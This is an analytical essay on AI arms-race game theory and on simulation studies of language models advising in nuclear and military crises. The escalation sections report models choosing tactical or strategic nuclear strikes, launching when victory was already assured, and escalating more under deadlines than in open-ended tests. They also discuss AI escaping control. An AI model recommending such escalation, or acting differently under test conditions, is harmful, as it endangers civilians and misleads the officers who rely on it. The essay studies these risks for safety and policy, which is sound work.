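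Swapping the 5 and the 3 gives each state 5 when both are deliberate and 3 when it alone is fast. Each state's best choice is then to be deliberate if its rival is deliberate (5 against 3), but still to be fast if its rival is fast (1 against 0). The two stable outcomes are therefore both deliberate and both fast, and both states prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit.

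In the stag hunt, the only reason to be fast is fear that the other side will be. How much reassurance a state needs depends on the payoffs. With these numbers, being deliberate has the higher expected payoff if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will be deliberate too. If being deliberate alone means losing a war, and that payoff drops from 0 to –8, the state needs to be about 82 percent sure. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, as opponents of a crash American programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued.

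### Which game are they playing?

The two games differ only in whether a state whose rival is moving slowly would rather move slowly too or get ahead. Recent writers have debated this mostly in relation to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The loser of that race may be at the winner's mercy, but the winner may also lose control of what it has built.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, shows how a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each state prefers to pause if the other does. Suppose a state that builds the system alone gains *W* if it works and loses *D* if it ends in disaster, and that neither state gains or loses anything if both pause. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if the loss is as large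 as the gain, and 10 percent if the loss is nine times as large.

The same thing can happen with command systems. The original payoffs change if a fast system on either side (or on both) brings a 10 percent chance of an accidental war, which leaves each state with –20. Being fast alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from both being deliberate, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But being deliberate alone is worth –2 and both being fast is worth –1.1, so a state that fears the other will be fast would still choose fast. Each would need to be about 64 percent sure that the other would be deliberate before it slowed down.

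*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls conditions like these a "suicide region". States race even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had started, because they expect coming second to be even worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar pattern among companies, which race towards a technology with negative expected value for them when the market is large enough.

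The most detailed recent model of states is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, while a state that wins after pausing is safe. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following boundaries:

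- Below about 1.6 times the benefit of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If coming second is less bad, with the loser keeping 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower boundary falls to about 0.8. There is also a region where one state is well ahead and only the other races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because racing is its only chance to catch up.

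Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite opinion polls, public statements by scientists, and the safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk is evidence against this, and is what one would expect from someone who thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma.

These models also apply only partly to command systems. A superintelligence that escapes control threatens everyone, so both states have the same reason to avoid it. When targeting software mistakes a school for a barracks, the victims are mostly the other state's people. A commander may deeply regret that and still think the faster system is worth having. The stag hunt therefore describes nuclear warning and launch, where a mistake could destroy both countries, better than it describes everyday targeting. Two states could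 be in a stag hunt over one part of their command networks and in a prisoner's dilemma over the rest.

### What an agreement would have to do

In a stag hunt, an agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other is testing its software properly, because neither then has a reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state that gains by cheating on an honest partner will still gain under inspection unless getting caught has consequences.

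With the payoffs above, the penalty for speeding up alone would have to be worth more than 2 to deter it. A penalty of 2.5, for example, cuts the payoff from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 each state gets when both go slow. But if the penalty applies only when the other state has stayed slow, two fast states still get 1 each, and a slow state facing a fast one still gets 0. The penalty therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each state still needs reassurance that the other will go slow.

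Neither government can see the other's payoffs. A state that planned to cheat would claim to want only mutual restraint, just as a sincere state would. Katzke and Futerman think that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the prisoner's dilemma and then dispute its payoffs. They argue that people overestimate the benefit of winning and that one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If they are right about the second point, the payoff of 5 for being fast alone is too high, since the rival would not stay slow for long. How much that helps depends on what happens when the same states face this choice repeatedly.

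### Richardson's equations

The game has one move, but real rivals adjust to each other over years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe that process with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* – *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* – *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. Each country builds faster when its rival has more arms, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly it reacts. It builds more slowly when it already has a lot, because arms are expensive. Richardson called this effect fatigue, and *a* and *b* measure its strength. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of how much its rival has.

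Suppose country B permanently adds one unit of arms. Country A eventually responds by adding *k*/*a* units, and B responds to each of those with *l*/*b* more, for a total of *kl*/*ab*. If that total is less than one, each round is smaller than the one before and the race levels off, so the condition for stability is *ab* > *kl*. If *kl* is larger than *ab*, each round is bigger than the one before.

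One stable case has *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 10, so *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1. Swapping the reaction and fatigue values gives an unstable case, where *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 4. Both countries start at zero.

| Each country's arms after | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 years | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| In the long run | 10 | No limit |

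For command systems, *x* might measure how much of a headquarters' work the software does, or how much checking the state has given up. It is hard to define *x* more precisely. Smith sees this vagueness as both the strength and the weakness of the equations, because they fit almost any rivalry but it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

One reason software could make a race less stable is that it is cheap. If new battleships strain the budget, the expense soon discourages a state from building more, but the American joint command programme is a tiny part of the defence budget. With so little financial restraint, even a moderate reaction to a rival's programme can be enough to make the race escalate out of control.

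Exaggeration can also make the race unstable. Suppose *k* and *l* are 0.8 and *a* and *b* are 1. The race is stable because *ab* (1) is greater than *kl* (0.64). If each side believes the other's systems are 50 percent better than they are, it reacts as though *k* and *l* were 1.2. Their product is then 1.44, and the race becomes unstable even though the systems themselves have not changed. Old information can have the same effect. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to a version of the equations and finds that a peaceful equilibrium becomes unstable once the lag is long enough.

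The evidence for the equations is thin, however. Richardson found that military spending by the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as his unstable case predicts. But spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, and we can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right. Smith reports that most surveys of later research found limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both openly became nuclear powers.

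Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Judging by the domestic pressures behind American and Chinese purchases, the constant terms *g* and *h* may matter more than the reaction terms *k* and *l*. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, the restraint terms *a* and *b* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 60, each country settles at 40. Even if diplomats could reduce *k* and *l* to zero, each would still settle at 30.

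### *Racing to the Precipice*

Richardson's equations cover the quantity of arms but not how carefully each side builds them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of competitors who trade safety for speed. It describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in a contest with a single winner.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* – *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 – *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 – *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

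Knowing one another's capability is dangerous when teams are closely matched, because the leader can see that it has little room for caution. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. The leader can set its safety at 0.2 and be sure of winning, because the second team would have to give up all its precautions just to draw level, and victory would then mean certain disaster. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could have kept that chance to 20 percent.

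Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall chance of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, the formulas produce these figures:

| | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 2), enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (*μ* = 1), enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
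| Skill matters less (*μ* = 1), enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the last row, though, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Lower enmity also reduces the danger in all three columns, which is one argument for better relations even between states that cannot agree on a limit.

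The race model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this with a contest in which the weaker side sometimes gets lucky, and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that when small leads rarely decide the race, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge. A state that learns it is far ahead can relax, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

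Command systems look more like the Emery-Xu case, at least in peacetime. The Pentagon would not lose a future war because the PLA finished a planning tool a month earlier, and officers on both sides need years to learn to use such tools. The race also has no single finish line. But a small lead in speed might matter much more during a battle, and a state planning for one may behave as though the race were always close.

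The kind of information the states exchange also matters. In the stag hunt, each state wants to know what precautions the other is taking. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the dangerous knowledge is about capability. An arrangement that showed that a rival tests its software for 12 months, but not how good the software is, would reveal the rival's precautions and little about its capability, though it might be difficult to show one without the other.

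### Do people really cut safety when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

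Players did not take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, although the researchers had predicted they would. A separate measure of each player's taste for risk did not predict what the player did either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move mattered most. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind, although this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

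This evidence is modest. The researchers looked for the patterns after their original predictions failed, and the players were members of the public playing for themselves, not senior military officers. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the results fit the worry that leaders respond more to a rival's latest move than to the size of the danger.

### Relative speed, hidden progress and missing tests

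The problem is worse for command systems than for ships or tanks, partly because a commander wants to be faster than the enemy, and only one side can be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is 1, equal progress cancels out. When two headquarters each cut a decision from 60 minutes to 10, neither gains on the other, and each loses 50 minutes in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. But if only one of them stayed at 60 minutes, it would be far behind.

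Speed does have some value of its own. A command system that needs an hour will always miss a launcher that drives away after 20 minutes, no matter how quickly the enemy's headquarters works. Both states can therefore gain by speeding up, but each gains the ability to destroy the other's launchers, so both may end up less secure.

Progress is also hard to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so states are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A satellite can photograph a new shipyard, but not a change in a command centre's software. Restraint is just as hard to see. If a state spent another six months on tests, its rival would probably not notice and would have no reason to reward the delay.

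Testing is then the easiest thing to cut, because a program that has had only half its tests still starts up as usual and may run well for years, until it meets a situation that nobody tried. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models leaves no room for a year of trials. The deadline does not show how many tests the Pentagon has dropped, but an official who wanted to meet it could save time by testing less.

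*Racing to the Precipice* may still be too pessimistic on this point, because every precaution in the model slows a team down. In practice, some testing makes a command system better at fighting. A tool that picks the wrong sensor for the weather loses battles, and officers who have seen it fail will stop using it. Armies therefore have their own reasons to look for common faults. The model is a much better fit for rare faults, such as a false warning that appears only in a nuclear crisis. Testing for these takes a long time, and officials who skip it will probably never find out whether that was a mistake.

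### Who decides for a state?

Almost all these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a simplification, and describe "nested games" within each country, such as the American election cycle, that can lead a government away from its own long-term interest.

The people who decide how fast to field command software have their own incentives. A programme manager judged by the number of users does best by fielding it quickly, whether China moves fast or slowly, and so does a supplier whose contract is up for renewal. If they set the pace, the result is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the president would rather go slowly as long as China did too, as in a stag hunt. But officers who distrust a new tool can slow its adoption, whatever their political leaders have ordered.

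Officials can also push a state to speed up by leaving mutual restraint out of the options they present. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did. It concluded that Britain should build. Similarly, a minister reading a modern staff paper that compared only being ahead of China, behind China and level with China would not learn that both states could choose a slower pace.

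## Do faster, AI-assisted decisions make escalation more likely?

Skipping tests and checks matters most if it makes a war more likely to start or grow. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's violence or scope, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody has yet observed a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides used AI-enabled command systems, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations, experiments with volunteers and the record of older warning computers. It gives fairly good reasons to worry about fast conventional fighting that could spread. It is much less clear that AI would make a leader more likely to misjudge a missile warning, and AI might make such a mistake less likely.

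### How speed could make a crisis worse

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, however good the defender's software is, but in a conventional battle the deadline depends on how fast the opponent can act. If a Chinese headquarters can find and strike an American missile launcher in ten minutes, the crew has less than ten minutes to move or fire it, even if their general would rather wait. An officer with a doubtful report then has less time to call someone and check it.

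Two fast systems can also push each other to escalate. Suppose two rival headquarters each use software that recommends an alert level one step above the other's, on a scale of 1 to 5. For either side alone, that is a cautious rule. Now suppose one side mistakes the other's routine exercise for a rise to level 1. It goes to 2, the rival to 3, the first to 4 and the rival to 5. Diplomats have four days to find the mistake if staff review each move overnight, but only 40 minutes if each move takes ten minutes.

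*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which human players handled a future crisis in East Asia. The forces on both sides included advanced autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines, much as a government might put bombers on alert. Because this was a single game with imaginary equipment, it can show that such escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen.

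Errors shared by two warning systems are harder to notice because they look like confirmation. Suppose a state has two independent systems, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the state instead runs both through one piece of software that falsely reports an attack on one day in 10,000, both will give the same false alarm about once every 27 years. Allies can share errors too. A NATO officer in Belgium who asks an American colleague for a second opinion may get the same mistake back if both are using Maven.

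A fourth danger is the fear of losing one's command system early. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, depends partly on what each side expects to have left if it waits. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, 50 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war its rival starts. Striking first then gives it the smaller expected loss only if it thinks the chance that the rival is about to attack is above 50 percent. If a surprise attack could also cut the state's forces off from their headquarters, raising the loss from being struck first to 250, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear that the state will strike first out of nervousness. If backup links reduce the loss from being struck first to 60, the threshold rises to 83 percent.

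Nuclear weapons make this worse where conventional and nuclear forces share networks, because an attack meant to stop tanks may look like an attempt to blind the nuclear forces. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India made such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended without the use of nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not always lead to nuclear retaliation.

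### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied what the software might advise. In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

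Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that did not have to match that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them in words, without numbers or ranks.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly. The opponent reduced its level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

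| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 escalated more when it faced a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, and in the other 12 the models knew on which turn the game would end. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A buyer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was very restrained.

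The models knew from the deadline when they would lose for good, but they did not have less time to think. The result is therefore better evidence about the fear of losing one's command system, when a leader also faces a last chance to act, than about having only five minutes to check a report. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

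The rules of the game encouraged escalation as well. The side that chose the more violent action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that escalated quickly was therefore, to some extent, playing well. Payne ran no games with human players under these rules, so we can't tell how much of the violence came from the models and how much from the scoring.

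An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more violent, but never with a milder one. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. Both were GPT-5.2's, so its 14 percent in the table is misleading. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

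Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that we can learn something about language models from such games, but deny that we can learn much about nuclear crises between people. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their deterrent is believed. Officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that reasoning about why a model behaves as it does is very uncertain.

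### A larger test with milder results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to national survival. Eight models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

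Every model selected nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 percent across models.

Jensen and colleagues' figure of below 2 percent is a share of answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games that long would include it. At 10 percent per decision, about 96 percent would. Real decisions aren't independent, but this arithmetic explains part of the gap, and the scoring in Payne's game may well explain much of the rest. Because the risk accumulates, a low rate per answer is not very reassuring in a long crisis in which staff consult the software hundreds of times.

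The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

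The models' choices depended heavily on which state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences of this kind may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But a planner who uses a model to play the enemy could overestimate how often that enemy would make nuclear threats, and might prepare accordingly.

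The test has no right answers and no human answers to compare with the models' answers. It also leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as sending a private message, consulting an ally or asking for more information. When the models could choose "none of the above" on a sample of prompts, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them.

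### Small changes in wording

A model's advice can change with details that have nothing to do with the crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision, with 30 runs for every combination of scenario and language. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike was pointless.

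Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched anyway in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up test, adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English raised the figure from 40 to 93 percent, while an instruction to write it in Japanese gave 37 percent. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives, which the prompt did not mention. Four of the other models launched at least 83 percent of the time in every scenario and language.

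We can't infer from these launch rates what the models would do in a real crisis, because the prompt stated that their leaders expected to win, and launching always guaranteed a win. Comparisons between conditions are more useful. One sentence about how to write the analysis more than doubled the launch rate. Officers who receive a recommendation may never see the instructions that the supplier or a technician added before their question.

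The same sensitivity can be used to make a model escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all the countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Their score added points for violent actions and subtracted them for peaceful ones. Instructing the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by 48 percent.

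Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is weak, because they tested one small model in one starting scenario, ran each version only ten times, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A commander who thought the calmer setting was causing defeat could also change it back. Still, the result suggests that whoever sets up a model partly decides how aggressive its advice will be.

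### The earlier experiments

Elbaum and Panter borrowed their game from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the study that first drew wide attention to the problem. In that study, copies of the same model played eight fictional countries. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models with three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

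All five models escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict the sudden jumps. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Later accounts often leave out how rare the extreme results were. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear moves were outliers, though most of the models produced some.

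Unlike these studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with people. In its war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president on a crisis with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

The teams could choose from 21 actions over two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the two more capable models matched the experts less closely. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let a new AI weapon pick targets automatically. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The simulated discussions were also unrealistically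 polite, so a general who used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would hear very little disagreement.

The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and told others that it was not, but this made no significant difference to what the experts recommended. The models in this study are now old, and most of the experts had an American point of view. But its design is more relevant to a defence ministry's needs than those of the other studies, because it provides a human baseline for judging the software.

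### Do people follow bad advice?

Over-reliance on software, or automation bias, has already contributed to soldiers' deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot batteries killed three people after aircraft were misidentified. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both machine and human failures, including a habit of relying on the automatic settings.

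Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched in about 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more trusting of its advice, until greater knowledge makes them more careful.

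The more relevant follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 and 18 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

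Future officers were less gullible than other people, and both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give an example of good advice being ignored. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

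The experiment may understate how strong automation bias would be in a command centre. The advice was often wrong, which puts people on their guard. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when the automation is nearly always right, as a good warning system would be. The cadets were also students earning a little course credit, with no enemy and no superior waiting for an answer. And they could see the aircraft for themselves, whereas an officer looking at a map of combined data often can't see the evidence behind it.

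The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but dangerous if an army shortens its tests and still tells its officers that the software has passed them.

### Three false alarms

In a few cases during the Cold War, warning systems indicated a nuclear attack, and people had minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

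On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected anything. They took about six minutes to conclude that there was no attack. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

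On 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes, sooner than missiles from Soviet territory. But the numbers kept changing, the displays at different command posts did not agree, and the sensors again showed nothing. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The system constantly sent test messages with zeros in the missile count, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. The false alarm happened again three days later.

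In the third case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He later said he had thought the odds were about even that the attack was real. The satellite had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

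In the two American cases, people found the computer's error because they could telephone the stations, which had their own data. An AI-enabled command system that combines all the sensors into one picture makes that check harder, unless its designers keep the separate feeds and the people who understand them. Petrov could not check a second source in time, so he relied on his judgement of what an American president would do. A language model might well produce the same argument, since it appears in many books, but a system that only classified flashes of light would not.

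Time mattered in all three cases, but six minutes was enough in 1979 because the officers knew whom to call. We cannot estimate from three successes how often people would catch a false alarm, especially since these cases are famous because they ended well. Relations between the two countries were bad in June 1980, but nobody was expecting an attack that week. The same warnings would have been much harder to dismiss during a war, after an enemy had already hit some of the radar stations.

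### How AI could calm a crisis

Better software might have helped in each of these cases. A simple program that compared the warnings with the raw sensor data could have flagged the errors within seconds in 1979, when simulated data caused the alarm, and in 1980. The 1983 error would have been harder to catch. A model trained on many examples of reflected sunlight could have recognised the pattern, but its designers would first have had to know about the problem. There are also no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a model on simulated ones.

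The strongest argument for AI in nuclear warning is that it could give leaders more time. In an invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the last 5 are needed to carry out any order.

| | Analysis by hand | Analysis with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and send the data | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Analyse the warning | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reach and brief the president | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
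| Left for the president to decide | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Carry out the order | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The president's time more than doubles, and officers could spend some of the extra eight minutes telephoning radar stations. American nuclear forces already use AI for part of this work. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning, which help to interpret large streams of data, are "now integral" to its mission. Kimball worries that the speed itself may weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them. The extra time helps only if the military gives it to the president. Planners could instead use it to prepare more attack options, or to raise the alarm sooner on weaker evidence.

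AI might also help before any missile is launched. In 1914, governments mobilised partly because they could not tell how far their neighbours had got. If AI helped commanders see that the enemy's tanks were still in their barracks, they would have less reason to assume that an attack was coming. Software that reroutes messages around damaged links would help too, because a state can wait if it expects its command system to survive an attack.

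Supporters of decision-support software can fairly object that most of the alarming experiments did not test such software. Payne's models played presidents, and the program carried out the actions they chose. Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Most nuclear-armed states have publicly ruled it out. A real staff would ask for several options, compare the answer with other sources and discard much of it. The software could also do a narrower job, such as listing innocent explanations for a worrying radar track. The critic of Payne's accident rule suggests letting AI systems veto a nuclear escalation but never start one, though this would undermine deterrence if an enemy could trigger the veto by deceiving the software.

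The objection limits what the simulations prove, but an AI adviser can still do harm without deciding anything. If a model includes a nuclear threat in a list of five options, the threat looks like a normal choice for officers to discuss. How much that matters depends on how people react, and the model-only games leave people out. The automation bias experiments include people, but their questions are about aircraft, not war. A more relevant experiment would put experienced officers through the same crisis without an AI adviser, with one, and with a deliberately aggressive one. Jensen and colleagues say research is still needed on how people and models interact in realistic settings.

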